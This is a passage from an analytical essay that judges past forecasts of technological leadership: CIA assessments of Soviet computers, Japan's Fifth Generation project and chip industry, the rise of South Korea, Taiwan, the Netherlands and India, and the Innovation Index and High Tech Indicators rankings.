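The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973) cites Soviet sources for a figure of 300,000 people working on Ryad, when the entire American computer industry employed about 172,000. The comparison is not exact, because the Ryad figure included factory workers and covered several countries. But the CIA estimated that 25,000 Americans could make 3,000 small Ryad systems a year, including the chips and other equipment, so the large workforce was partly a sign of low productivity.

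The Soviet Union also planned to train 160,000 computer specialists between 1971 and 1975, including 50,000 systems analysts, who work out how an organisation should use its computers. The CIA expected the plan to fail. Many of the universities doing the training had no computer and none had a Ryad, whereas American manufacturers gave their analysts several years of specialised training after university. A forecaster who counted the new specialists would have missed these differences in training.

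Soviet officials seemed to be planning to build 3,000 to 5,000 Ryad computers a year by 1975. The CIA compared the parts needed for the lower figure with what Soviet factories were making.

| Component | Needed for 3,000 Ryads | Estimated Soviet output in 1972 |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | 50–60 million | 30–40 million |
| Magnetic core memory | 6 billion bits | 2 billion bits |
| Magnetic disk units | 10,000 | Almost none |

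The CIA also found no sign of new assembly plants and predicted that the Soviet bloc would make only a few hundred Ryads in 1975. Goodman later reported that production in the five years to 1975 may have reached only a third of the plan. The CIA was right that the programme would fall far short of its plan, though its figure may have been too low.

### "Little Prospect for Catching Up"

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) estimated that Soviet general-purpose computers were about seven years behind Western ones in the mid-1970s. It predicted that the gap would grow, and that in the late 1980s the Soviet bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s.

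*Soviet Computer Technology: Little Prospect for Catching Up*, a fuller CIA assessment published in March 1985, concludes that the United States led in every field of general-purpose computing.

| Technology | Estimated American lead |
|---|---|
| Semiconductor memory | 3 to 5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4 to 6 years |
| Large software systems | 5 to 10 years |
| Mainframes | 7 to 8 years |
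| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |

For most of the hardware, the analysts compared the dates on which American and Soviet customers first received equivalent products. This method overstates the position of a country that can make a few good machines but not many. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the analysts suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. Allowing for quantity, quality and cost added about four years to the Soviet lag in mainframes.

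The CIA expected the American lead over the Soviet Union to keep growing through the 1980s. Most of the causes it listed were in how the Soviet economy worked. It did not base its forecast on a shortage of capable Soviet engineers, although it thought the country might have too few experienced programmers with clearance for secret work.

### Why capable engineers fell behind

Production quotas were one of the main causes. Goodman explains that planners might judge a computer factory first by how many central processors it made and only then by how many printers and disk drives. Managers concentrated on the processors and neglected installation and repairs, so replacing a faulty part could take a year. They also had little reason to innovate, because a new model meant finding new suppliers and retraining staff, and a very successful year could raise the next year's quota.

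Design and production were also in separate organisations. A research institute designed a computer, and a government committee then assigned it to a factory, which sometimes could not make it. This was still a problem at the end of the 1980s. *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union* (Goodman, McHenry and Wolcott, 1989) describes how the Academy of Sciences designed most of the fastest machines but had no factories, so industrial ministries often had to rework large parts of its designs.

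A factory in Yerevan shows how other weaknesses could make a good design fail. The Soviet Union bought the plant from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but according to the CIA it produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because Soviet metals were so poor. The Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the factory.

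Goodman puts more weight on isolation. The Soviet Union read Western journals and obtained Western machines, but it kept most of its specialists from travelling and so lost the personal contact through which engineers learn best. Secrecy also stopped knowledge from spreading between Soviet institutes. East Germany and Hungary had more contact with the West and may have had stronger computing per head, which gives Goodman's view some support. East Germany's Ryad computer could run an unmodified IBM operating system, while Hungarian engineers failed to run an IBM program on a Soviet-designed model. But East Germany had also inherited a good office-machine industry, so contact with the West was not its only advantage.

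Isolation probably mattered less than incentives by the 1970s. Soviet contact with Western computing increased greatly after the Soviets decided to copy IBM, yet their mainframes still lagged by seven or eight years in 1985. Western export controls partly explain the lag because they made it harder to buy chip-making equipment.

### How good were the forecasts?

The CIA was right that the Soviet Union would not catch up. Goodman and colleagues report that the BESM-6, which dated from the mid-1960s, was still the main computer used in Soviet science in the late 1980s. They thought three or four of the much faster Elbrus-2 machines might be in use, whereas the American company Cray had delivered an average of seven supercomputers a year between 1976 and 1984. The Soviet designers expected to have the next model, the Elbrus-3, in series production by 1995, but it never got beyond a prototype.

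The details of the forecasts were less accurate. The 1980 forecast implied that the lag would double to about 15 years by the late 1980s, but by 1985 the lag in first deliveries of mainframes had hardly changed. The 1985 report predicted that the American lead would grow by one to three years by 1986. The report used information from November 1984, and a country that makes no progress falls behind by only one year each year, so a three-year increase was impossible if the CIA was still measuring by delivery dates. The CIA also gave the Soviet Union an even chance of a major breakthrough in a field where it was investing heavily, such as optical computing, but no such breakthrough rescued the Soviet computer industry.

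The most optimistic forecast was based on resources. Goodman wrote in 1979 that one could make a reasonable case that the Soviet bloc had the world's second-largest computer company, with "fairly bright" long-term prospects, because only IBM could match its combination of money, people and central control. Most of the article explains why Soviet institutions used those resources badly, and that explanation was a much better guide to the next ten years.

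American intelligence was more accurate about computers than about early Soviet missiles, partly because analysts could see the products. Soviet manufacturers published catalogues, exhibited at trade fairs in Leipzig and Budapest, and sold machines to Eastern Europe. The Soviet decision to copy IBM also let analysts compare the date of an IBM model with that of its Soviet equivalent. Mirror-imaging, the assumption that the Soviets would do as the Americans did, had misled analysts about the Moon race, but the Soviet computer programme did follow the American path.

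The simple baseline would also have predicted that the United States would lead, but the CIA also estimated how large the gap was and explained, mostly correctly, why it would last.

### The Fifth Generation

As American worries about Soviet computers faded, Japan became the expected challenger. In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, which would reason about knowledge instead of just processing data. Edward Feigenbaum, a leading American AI researcher, and the writer Pamela McCorduck argued in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that these computers would dominate the industry by the 1990s and that the United States would be in serious trouble without an organised response. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The great race*, they predicted that the first country to introduce the machines could rise to economic and strategic preeminence.

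The project's leader, Kazuhiro Fuchi, borrowed about 40 researchers, all under 35, from Japan's main computer companies. They planned to build machines with many processors working in parallel and to use logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The project grew to about 100 engineers and cost ¥54 billion, or $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). The total cost was less than a third of IBM's annual research and development spending in the late 1970s.

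The researchers built working parallel machines, but not the intelligent computers that had worried Americans. Ordinary computers were improving so quickly that few customers needed specialised ones. By June 1992, according to a New York Times story reproduced by San José State University, the project had missed many of its goals and the government was offering its software for free, even to foreigners.

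John McCarthy's *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) predicted this outcome well. McCarthy expected the engineers to succeed in building parallel logic machines, but doubted that they could make computers intelligent within ten years, because this required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited the project, he asked who was working on giving computers common sense, his own research area, and was told "no-one". That answer was more useful for predicting the outcome than knowing how able the 40 researchers were.

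The warning had some effect, but it probably doesn't explain why American companies stayed ahead. The US government began its own large programme in 1983, which also failed to produce the thinking machines it aimed for. American successes in personal computers came from companies that were already strong. The month it discussed the book, COMPUTE! (1983) noted that the big names in personal computers were all American, including IBM, Apple and Commodore.

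Feigenbaum was closer to right about how Japanese companies would use the technology. In 1994, after leading a study of expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), he said that Japanese companies adopted them without endless analysis. One company was saving about $8 million a year, according to the Stanford University News Service. This counts somewhat against Ding's argument that Japan was slow to spread computing through its economy, though expert systems were only a small part of computing.

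### Japan and memory chips

Other people who warned about Japan in the 1980s were right. In 1980 Richard Anderson, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, reported that memory chips from three Japanese suppliers failed much less often than those from three American ones. Japanese companies soon overtook American ones in sales, and Intel left the memory business in 1985. By 1987 Japan was making about three-quarters of the world's DRAM, the main type of memory chip. That year a Pentagon advisory panel warned that the United States was losing its lead in chip manufacturing.

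The table shows which country's companies led in several products. The judgements are the author's, based on approximate sales.

| Product | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory chips (DRAM) | United States | Japan | South Korea | South Korea |
| Machines that print chips | United States | Japan | Japan | Netherlands |
| Microprocessors for computers | United States | United States | United States | United States |
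| Personal computer software | United States | United States | United States | United States |
| Contract chipmaking | – | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan |
| Internet services | – | – | United States | United States |

The forecast that Japan would lead computing was therefore good for memory chips and the machines that print them, at least for about ten years, but bad for microprocessors, software and the internet. Japan also had the world's fastest supercomputer for parts of the 1990s and again from 2002 to 2004.

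Memory chips suited Japan's strengths. Every company made nearly the same product, so success depended on low defect rates, low costs and enough money to build the next factory. A processor's value depended much more on the software that ran on it. After IBM chose an Intel processor and Microsoft software for its personal computer in 1981, programmers wrote for that combination because it had the most users, and users bought it because it had the most programs. A Japanese company could have made a better processor and still attracted few customers. The internet then grew out of American research networks, and its first large companies had American investors and a huge home market.

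Counts of engineers would have supported both the good forecast and the bad one, because they gave no reason to expect Japan to do better in memory chips than in software. In 1990 Japan awarded about 81,000 first degrees in engineering and the United States about 65,000, although Japan had half as many people.

### South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands

The countries that later took over parts of the chip industry barely appeared in most talent statistics. The paper counts below are approximate and come from US National Science Foundation compilations for 1988.

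| Country | Scientific papers | Papers per million people | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 178,000 | 730 | Led in processors and software |
| Japan | 34,000 | 280 | Lost its lead in memory |
| Soviet Union | 32,000 | 110 | Led in none of these products |
| India | 8,900 | 11 | Large exporter of software services |
| Netherlands | 8,600 | 580 | Led in chip-printing machines |
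| Taiwan | 1,400 | 70 | Led in contract chipmaking |
| South Korea | 800 | 19 | Led in memory |

South Korea published fewer papers than any other country in the table, yet Samsung became the largest maker of DRAM in the early 1990s. Engineering degrees were a better indicator. South Korea awarded about 28,000 in 1990, or about 650 per million people, which equaled Japan's rate and was two and a half times the US rate. But the Soviet Union was awarding roughly 1,000 per million by its own broad definition, so this indicator would have ranked it above all three.

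Samsung entered the business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. It lost money for several years but kept building factories, with support from the rest of the Samsung group and cheap credit that the government encouraged. In 1986 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to stop selling chips cheaply, and the higher prices helped Samsung. By common estimates, Samsung's first DRAM came about four years after the leaders' equivalent, but by 1988 the company was about six months behind. A forecaster who measured product lags, as the CIA did for the Soviet Union, could have seen South Korea catching up before it took the lead.

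That method would not have worked for Taiwan. When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, its manufacturing process was at least two generations behind Intel's. TSMC succeeded at first because it made chips only for other companies and did not compete with them, so small firms could design chips without paying for a factory. Contract chipmaking hardly existed as a separate business when forecasters were worrying about Japan, so they would have had to predict the business itself before they could ask which country would lead in it.

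The Netherlands had excellent science for its size, but so did Switzerland, Sweden and Israel. The electronics company Philips and a smaller Dutch firm set up ASML in 1984 to make the machines that print circuits onto chips. ASML started with a few dozen employees and an outdated machine. About ten companies were competing in that market, and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon were soon ahead. ASML did not overtake Nikon in sales until about 2002.

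ASML's later monopoly in extreme ultraviolet machines depended heavily on foreign talent. American national laboratories did much of the early research, the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors, and an American company that ASML bought in 2013 developed the light source. Dutch engineers had the difficult job of integrating this work. A count of skilled people in the Netherlands would therefore have missed many of the skills that ASML drew on.

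School test scores were a surprisingly good indicator for these three countries. In an international science study between 1983 and 1986, Dutch 14-year-olds came third of 17 countries and South Korean ten-year-olds tied with Japan for first place. In 1991, Taiwan and South Korea had the best mathematics scores among countries that tested a full cross-section of 13-year-olds. But in the earlier science study, Hungary came first among 14-year-olds, and the United States, which led in processors and software, was in the bottom four. The scores also couldn't show what each country would be good at.

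The table of leaders allows a rough comparison of the talent indicators with the baseline, which predicts that each leading country will keep its lead. For the five products that existed in 1990, the baseline gives the correct 2010 leader for three. Predicting that the United States, the country with the most papers, would lead in all five would have been right for two. Predicting the country with the most new engineers would have been right for none, whether that country is the Soviet Union or, excluding communist countries, Japan. The baseline and both talent indicators missed the two changes of leader, in memory and in printing machines.

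### India's programmers

India is the best example of a country with many skilled people in computing but little frontier hardware. Its software exports were worth about $100 million in 1990. Its technology industry now employs more than five million people and exports over $200 billion of services a year, mostly by writing and maintaining software for foreign clients. If leadership means exporting the most of these services, India's supply of English-speaking engineers was a good predictor.

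India did not produce chips or computers that could compete with the best. It opened a state-owned chip factory at Mohali in 1984, three years before Chang founded TSMC. A fire destroyed the factory in 1989, and it did not resume production until 1997, when its technology was many years out of date. High tariffs, unreliable electricity and a small home market made it hard for private companies to do better. Software firms avoided most of these problems because they could start with some computers and a satellite link. In 2024 the Indian company Tata and a Taiwanese partner began building the country's first large commercial chip factory, based on a type of process that TSMC first used in 2011.

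Engineers in India help design frontier chips, but mostly for foreign companies. Texas Instruments opened a design centre in Bangalore in 1985, and many other chip companies followed. By industry estimates, about a fifth of the world's chip designers now work in India. These engineers appear in India's workforce statistics, but the processors they help design for American companies count towards the American lead.

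## How accurate were rankings built to forecast technological leadership?

Most of the forecasters discussed so far mixed national statistics with their own judgement, which makes it hard to tell how much the statistics contributed. Two American projects instead combined many statistics into a composite index, a single score for each country, and used it to forecast which countries would lead. The researchers published their formulas and results, so their forecasts can be checked for accuracy.

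### The Innovation Index

In *The new challenge to America's prosperity*, Porter and Stern (1999) warned that the United States could lose its place as the world's leading innovator. Michael Porter taught at Harvard Business School and Scott Stern at MIT. The Council on Competitiveness, a group of American business, labour and academic leaders, published their work that March. According to IndustryWeek's *Researchers See U.S. Losing 'Top Innovator' Status*, they ranked the United States first of 17 industrialised countries in 1995, followed by Switzerland, Japan, Sweden and Germany. They projected that, without a change of policy, the United States would fall to third in 1999 and sixth in 2005, behind Japan, Finland, Switzerland, Denmark and Sweden.

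Porter and Stern measured innovation by the number of US patents per head that each country's inventors received. They worked with Jeffrey Furman on a statistical model to explain this number and published it in full in 2002. NBER's *What Drives R and D Productivity?* (2001) describes how they used data from 17 rich countries between 1973 and 1996 to find which national characteristics went with more patents. These included patent protection, openness to trade, and the shares of research that companies paid for and universities carried out.

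Gans (2006), in *The Economic Case for Public Support of Science and Innovation*, includes an update of the model by Joshua Gans and Richard Hayes, with data from 1973 to 2004. Its main terms were

ln(patents two years later) = 1.22 ln(research staff) + 0.11 ln(research spending) + 0.78 ln(income per head) + 0.10 (education spending as % of GDP) + 0.11 (patent protection, rated out of 10) + other terms

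The index is the predicted number of patents divided by population. In this version, 10% more research staff was associated with about 12% more patents, while 10% more research spending was associated with only 1% more. The index therefore relied heavily on a talent indicator, but staff and spending usually rise together, so the model may not separate their effects well.

The model links a country's resources to its patents only two or three years later, so to forecast 2005, Porter and Stern had to assume how each country's resources would change. Recent American trends were poor. According to SSTI's *New report questions US ability lead innovation*, they found that American investment in the foundations of innovation had peaked in 1985 and that the country's index had been flat in the early 1990s. Scandinavian countries were investing more.

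### Scoring the projection for 2005

Gans and Hayes recalculated the index for every year from 1975 to 2004. The table compares the 1999 projection with their 2004 ranking and the patents that inventors in these and other OECD countries received in 2005.

| Country | Projected place in 2005 | Place in the recalculated index, 2004 | Place in actual patents per head, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 1 |
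| Finland | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Switzerland | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Denmark | 4 | 5 | Below 5 |
| Sweden | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| United States | 6 | 1 | 2 |

Porter and Stern correctly predicted that Japan would rank first in patents per person. Japan had 237 per million people. But the United States was a close second with 222, far ahead of Finland with 137. The United States would have fallen behind Sweden only if it had lost more than two-fifths of its patents.

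On the recalculated index, the United States came first and Japan sixth, the reverse of the projection. Spearman's ρ for these six countries is −0.6, so the projected order was worse than a random one on average. The projection was better at identifying which countries would rise. Four of its top five were in the top five in 2004, compared with three of the top five from 1995. But the 1995 list correctly put the United States first.

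The two versions of the index also give different leaders for 1995. Gans and Hayes put Japan slightly ahead of the United States, by 147.9 predicted patents per million people to 143.8, whereas Porter and Stern had the United States first. It is hard to score a forecast that the leader will change if revised data can change which country was leading when the forecast was made.

It is unlikely that Porter and Stern's warning prevented the decline by changing policy, which their projection had assumed would stay the same. In the recalculated index for 2000, the United States was already 34% ahead of Japan. Because of the two-year lag, that figure depends on staff and spending in 1998, the year before the report came out. American research spending recovered from about 2.4% of GDP in 1994 to 2.7% in 2000, mostly because companies spent more, so Porter and Stern had extended a weak trend that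 was already ending when they wrote.

### The technologies that mattered in 2005

Patents are only a proxy for technological leadership. MIT Technology Review's *In Search of Innovation* objected at the time that the index "doesn't measure innovation", because companies such as the computer maker Dell had succeeded with new manufacturing and sales methods that they could not patent. This table scores the projection a second way, by which countries' companies led in particular products. The judgements are the author's, based on approximate sales.

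| Product | Leader around 2005 | Leader around 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet services | United States | United States |
| Processors for computers | United States | United States |
| Personal computer software | United States | United States |
| Aircraft engines | United States | United States |
| Mobile phones | Finland | South Korea |
| Mobile network equipment | Sweden | Sweden |
| Wind turbines | Denmark | China |
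| Industrial robots | Japan | Japan |
| Solar cells | Japan | China |
| Memory chips | South Korea | South Korea |

The five countries that Porter and Stern expected to be ahead of the United States led in five of these ten products in 2005, but in only two by 2015. The United States led in four in both years. Finland, Sweden and Denmark did very well for countries of five to nine million people. *America and the World* (Ezell, 2009) still used Danish wind power and Japanese robotics as examples of fields where the United States was behind. Finland's lead depended on one company, Nokia, which lost the phone market after Apple introduced the iPhone in 2007.

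The index also underestimated South Korea. Gans and Hayes ranked it 18th in 2004, behind Iceland and Ireland, with 29 predicted patents per million people. Korean inventors were receiving about 90, and Korean companies had led in memory chips for more than ten years. The 1999 ranking of 17 countries left out South Korea, Taiwan and China.

For another project, the Council on Competitiveness had surveyed more than 100 heads of research at companies, universities and national laboratories about health, information technology, advanced materials and cars. According to *The New Competitive Landscape*, in Issues in Science and Technology, these research heads were uneasy about the long term, but there was no "imminent threat" to American leadership in any of these sectors. Information technology executives expected Japan and South Korea to become strong competitors once their economies recovered.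 That was a good forecast for South Korea, and the survey reflected American strength better than the projected fall to sixth did.

### Georgia Tech's High Tech Indicators

The other project began at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 1987, with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Alan Porter, one of its leaders, is not the Porter of the Innovation Index. According to *Move over US* (2008), a Georgia Tech press release, the concern at the time was which country would be the "next Japan" in exporting technology. *Anticipating the future high-tech competitiveness of nations* (Roessner, Porter and colleagues, 1996) describes four input scores designed to indicate how well a country would compete about 15 years later.

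| Input score | Statistics used | Examples of what experts rated |
|---|---|---|
| National orientation | Investment risk | Government strategy, entrepreneurial spirit |
| Socioeconomic infrastructure | School and university enrolment | Mobility of capital, openness to foreign firms |
| Technological infrastructure | Number of research scientists and engineers, computer purchases | Training of scientists, mastery of technology |
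| Productive capacity | Electronics production | Skilled labour, local suppliers, managers |

Each score runs from 0 to 100, so the four add up to a maximum of 400. The output score, called technological standing, is the average of three figures, also on a scale of 0 to 100:

technological standing = (high-tech exports + electronics exports + experts' rating of current production) / 3

Under these formulas, measures of education and skilled people make up only about a fifth of the combined input score. The High Tech Indicators therefore test whether talent predicts leadership when combined with industry, investment and policy.

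The researchers' own tests gave limited support to the 15-year model. Jin and Newman (1999), in *Changes in National Technological Competitiveness*, compared input scores for 1990 and 1993 with output in 1999 and reported "intriguing relationships", but the lags were only nine and six years. Porter, Roessner and colleagues (2006), in *High Tech Indicators*, wrote that results since 1987 "suggest refining that model". Technological infrastructure and productive capacity seemed to matter more in the short term than the other two inputs, and both the level of a country's inputs and any rise in them seemed to matter.

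The published scores also allow a comparison with the baseline of assuming that countries keep their places. For the 28 countries with scores in 1993, Spearman's ρ between inputs that year and output in 2005 is 0.74, compared with 0.81 between output in 1993 and output in 2005. The baseline therefore worked slightly better than the scores designed to predict change. Both methods put Japan first, but the United States led in 2005. The lag is 12 years rather than 15, which is close enough for a reasonable test.

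### Did the indicators foresee China's rise?

The biggest change in the High Tech Indicators was China's rise. In 2007 it overtook the United States on technological standing.

| Year | China, inputs | China, output | United States, inputs | United States, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 180.4 | 20.7 | 331.2 | 90.0 |
| 1996 | 182.0 | 22.5 | 344.8 | 91.4 |
| 1999 | 205.6 | 44.2 | 349.6 | 95.4 |
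| 2003 | 222.8 | 49.3 | 341.7 | 93.9 |
| 2005 | 264.8 | 73.9 | 337.9 | 82.9 |
| 2007 | 269.0 | 82.8 | 354.8 | 76.1 |

The input scores did not predict China's rise to first place. In 1993, about 15 years before it got there, China ranked 16th of 28 countries on output and 21st on inputs, so a forecaster who trusted the model would have expected its position to decline. China's inputs hardly changed between 1993 and 1996, yet its output score almost doubled in the next three years. By 1999 it ranked seventh of 33 countries on output but still 22nd on inputs, behind India and Hungary. Its inputs rose fastest after its exports had already grown sharply, so the indicators mostly reflected China's rise after it had begun.

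Looking for countries with improving inputs, as Porter and colleagues suggested, would have helped only a little. Between 1993 and 1999, India, Australia and Canada had the largest gains in inputs, and China had the sixth largest. Over the next six years, China's output score rose by almost 30 points. Australia's rose by about four, India's fell slightly and Canada's fell by almost eight.

The Georgia Tech researchers forecast more accurately when they extended China's trend after 2005. In *Move over US*, they forecast that China would soon pass the United States in the ability to develop basic science and technology, turn it into products and sell them. China later moved ahead in highly cited papers and in making batteries and solar panels, but not in aircraft engines or the most advanced chips. The four input scores alone did not support this forecast, because China was still behind the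 United States on all of them. Nils Newman, one of the researchers, relied on how quickly China was improving and how much room it had to improve.

Extending trends in the Innovation Index worked for China but failed for the United States. One difference is that China's trend was much larger and had lasted about ten years, while the American trend consisted of a few weak years after the Cold War. A forecaster can use a trend's size and length as a rough guide to whether it will continue, but two cases are too few to show how reliable that guide is.

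### Exports assembled from foreign parts

China's first place also depended on how the researchers measured output. Porter, Newman and colleagues (2008) acknowledged in *High Tech Indicators* that this result partly reflected "certain peculiarities" of their method, though they thought China's real progress was more important. Export statistics count the full price of a product, even if most of its parts come from abroad. In 2005, for example, an Apple iPod cost about $144 to make. Assembly in China accounted for about $4 of that, but the whole $144 would count as a Chinese export.

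China's 2005 score depended heavily on which indicators were included. China scored 100 on electronics exports, the highest of any country, but 0.3 on royalties and licence fees, which foreigners pay to use a country's inventions. The United States scored 65 on electronics exports and 100 on royalties. When Porter and colleagues recalculated technological standing, adding royalties and exports of services and leaving out expert opinion, China's score fell from 89% of the American score to 46%, though its rank fell only from second to third.

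These scores are also relative to the leading country. When China's electronics exports grew, the American score fell even if American exports did not fall. The drop in American technological standing from 95.4 in 1999 to 76.1 in 2007 therefore does not show that American technology got worse.

### Expert opinion on both sides

The researchers asked the same experts about a country's inputs and its current production, which is part of the output score. An expert impressed by a country's exports might also rate its managers and scientists highly. This would make inputs and outputs appear more closely related than they were, especially when comparing scores from the same year. Electronics production is also counted in the inputs, while electronics exports are counted in the output.

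In 2005 the experts also forecast each country's technology production 15 years ahead. Their average ratings put Japan first, followed by South Korea and China. The United States came ninth, behind Malaysia and Israel. The high ratings for South Korea and China look reasonable in hindsight, but Malaysia and Israel did not overtake the United States.

One likely reason for the odd order is that 94% of the experts rated only one country, so mostly different people rated Malaysia and the United States, and they may have had different standards. There were also only about 11 experts per country, and their answers to a typical question had a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a five-point scale. Each average could easily be off by 0.2 points, while Malaysia's lead over the United States was less than 0.1.

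Replacing the experts with statistics changed some ranks a great deal. On the combined inputs for 2005, Spain rose from 24th to 10th and Israel fell from 6th to 20th. Neither country had changed, so a forecaster would have needed other evidence to decide which version to believe. The Australian tracker of highly cited papers avoids this problem by using a single kind of data, but it leaves out everything that papers do not measure.

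### Per-head scores and national totals

The Innovation Index measured patents per head, while the High Tech Indicators mostly used national totals. A per-head score is useful for judging how inventive a country is for its size, but it can mislead about which country will dominate a technology. Gans and Hayes put Finland's predicted patents at 206 per million people in 2004, or about 1,070 in total. If the American rate had fallen to 100 per million, less than half of Finland's, the United States would still have had more than 29,000 patents.

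Totals have the opposite weakness, because a large country can score highly without being advanced. Porter and colleagues did not adjust for population because they wanted to measure competition in trade rather than how developed each country was. This let them record China's growing importance while the country was still fairly poor.

Other composite indexes disagree just as much. Australia is among the ten most innovative countries on some indexes and outside the top 100 on others, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *What do international indicators say about innovation?* The choice of countries can matter even more than the formula. The High Tech Indicators covered 33 countries but not Finland or Denmark, which Porter and Stern expected to pass the United States, and the 1999 Innovation Index ranking covered 17 countries but not China.

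## What did the better forecasts look at?

The Innovation Index and the High Tech Indicators combined talent statistics with money, policy and expert opinion, but neither reliably identified the leader. Forecasters who did better mostly used other evidence. The table compares eleven American forecasts of foreign technology. Its last column gives the author's judgement of whether each forecaster rated the foreign country too high or too low.

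| Date | Forecaster and forecast | Main evidence | Horizon | Outcome | Foreign capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton: German atomic bombs in 1943 | Reputation of German physicists, uranium and heavy water supplies | 1 year | No German bomb | Overestimated |
| 1946 | Seitz and Bethe: a determined country could build a bomb in about five years | Steps in the American project | 5 years | Soviet test in 1949 | Slightly underestimated |
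| July 1948 | CIA: Soviet bomb most probably in mid-1953 | Pre-war surveys of uranium ore | 5 years | Soviet test in 1949 | Underestimated |
| March 1957 | US intelligence: Soviet satellite possible that year | Missile work, public statements | 9 months | Sputnik in October 1957 | About right |
| April 1957 | Teller: the best scientists will be in Russia | Soviet science education | 10 years | Americans won far more prizes | Overestimated |
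| February 1960 | US intelligence: 140 to 200 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1961 | Test flights, factory capacity, assumed Soviet aims | 16 months | About half a dozen at most | Overestimated |
| August 1964 | US intelligence: probably no Chinese test that year | Photographs of the test site and reactors | 4 months | Test in October 1964 | Slightly underestimated |
| March 1967 | US intelligence: Soviet Moon landing most likely in 1970 or 1971 | Photographs of the launch complex, tests still needed | 3 to 4 years | No landing | Overestimated |
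| 1983 | Feigenbaum and McCorduck: Japanese computers will dominate | Japan's research plan and team | About 10 years | Project missed many goals | Overestimated |
| March 1985 | CIA: the Soviet Union will not catch up in computers | Product delivery dates, factory output | About 5 years | It did not catch up | About right |
| March 1999 | Porter and Stern: five countries will out-innovate the United States | Research staff, spending and policy | 6 years | Only Japan had more US patents per head | Overestimated |

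Six of the forecasts were too high, three were too low and two were about right. All three underestimates were of nuclear weapons programs, to which the Soviet and Chinese governments had given exceptional priority. The four forecasts that relied most on the quality of a country's scientists or its research effort (by Compton, Teller, Feigenbaum and McCorduck, and Porter and Stern) were all too high.

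The better forecasts used evidence about specific programmes, such as which steps remained, whether a missile was nearly ready or when customers had received a computer. This evidence did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The CIA discounted the calcium shipments in 1948, and in 1967 a correct reading of the Soviet Moon schedule could not show that the rocket would fail.

Some of the difference is due to how far ahead the forecasts looked, since it is easier to forecast nine months ahead than ten years. But the missile estimate of 1960 looked only 16 months ahead and was more than twenty times too high, while the CIA's computer forecast held for five years. The sample is also skewed, because an alarming forecast is more likely to become famous than a calm one that turns out to be right.

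### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging, or expecting a foreign programme to copy one's own, can lead to errors in both directions because it means guessing both what the other country wants and how it will get it.

Forecasters tend to overestimate a rival when they assume it has the same goal as their own country. American analysts, for example, credited the Soviet Union with a Moon-landing programme before it had one. Forecasters also tend to underestimate a rival that starts later, because they assume it must do all the work the leader did, when it can avoid the leader's failures. General Groves estimated how long the Soviet Union would take to build the bomb as if it had to copy every American route, though it needed only one.

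Suppose a country spent four years on two designs that failed, then four more on a third that worked. A rival that knows which design worked may need only four years, but an analyst who assumes it will take as long as the first country did will predict eight. If the rival also started three years before anyone noticed, the predicted date will be seven years too late. If the rival never wanted the technology, the analyst will have predicted something that doesn't happen.

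The assumption is safer when there is evidence for it, as there was once the Soviet Union had decided to copy IBM.

### Why a poor country can lead in one field

National totals don't show how a government divides its people among projects. Suppose a rich country has 10,000 first-rate engineers and assigns 3% of them to rockets, while a poorer one has 4,000 and assigns 20%. The poorer country then has 800 first-rate rocket engineers and the rich one has 300. The poorer country can also give its rocket project the best materials and factories it has.

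Concentration works best when the government is the only customer and will accept a high cost for each unit, as with the first atomic bombs and satellites. It works much less well for airliners or computers, which need customers who are free to buy something else and thousands of competent suppliers. Concentration also takes good engineers away from those suppliers. The Soviet Union could therefore be first into space even though its computer factories struggled to make disk drives.

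A government's priorities are hard to measure, even for a large intelligence service. Until 1976 the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union spent about 6% to 8% of its national output on defence. It then raised the estimate to 11% to 13%, more than twice the American share. The main reason was that the agency had concluded Soviet industry was less efficient than it had thought, so the same weapons cost more to make. The new figure suggested both a stronger commitment to military technology and a weaker economy behind it.

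### Money, production experience and existing industry

In Shelton and colleagues' data, high-technology manufacturing was more closely related to business spending on research than to the number of researchers, but the data covered only one year. Studies of companies give more evidence about what happens over time.

Manufacturers' costs usually fall as they gain experience. Engineers describe this with a learning curve, in which the cost of the xth unit is

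C(x) = C(1) · x⁻ᵇ

where b measures how quickly the maker learns. If cost falls by 20% each time total output doubles, b is about 0.32, and a company that has made eight times as many units as its rival has a unit cost about half as high (0.8³ = 0.51). In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested several formulas on past data for 62 technologies. This one predicted later costs best, slightly ahead of a steady yearly decline.

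*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) measured the effect in memory chips. Costs fell by about 20% with each doubling of output, and a company learned three times as much from each additional chip it made as from each one a rival made. But it learned as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones, and experience with one generation of chips helped little with the next. This suggests that a production lead is valuable for a few years and that each new generation gives outsiders another chance. Samsung's success fits this pattern, though it also needed enough money to keep building factories while it made losses.

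Experience in a related industry can also matter. *Dominance by Birthright* (Klepper and Simons, 2000) found that American television makers that had made radios survived longer and won larger market shares than other entrants. A forecaster in 1945 could have learned more from a list of radio companies than from a count of electrical engineers. But none of these company studies tested headcounts alongside experience, so they can't show how much a headcount would have added.

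### Ding's case for ordinary engineers

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024) that forecasters should give diffusion more weight.

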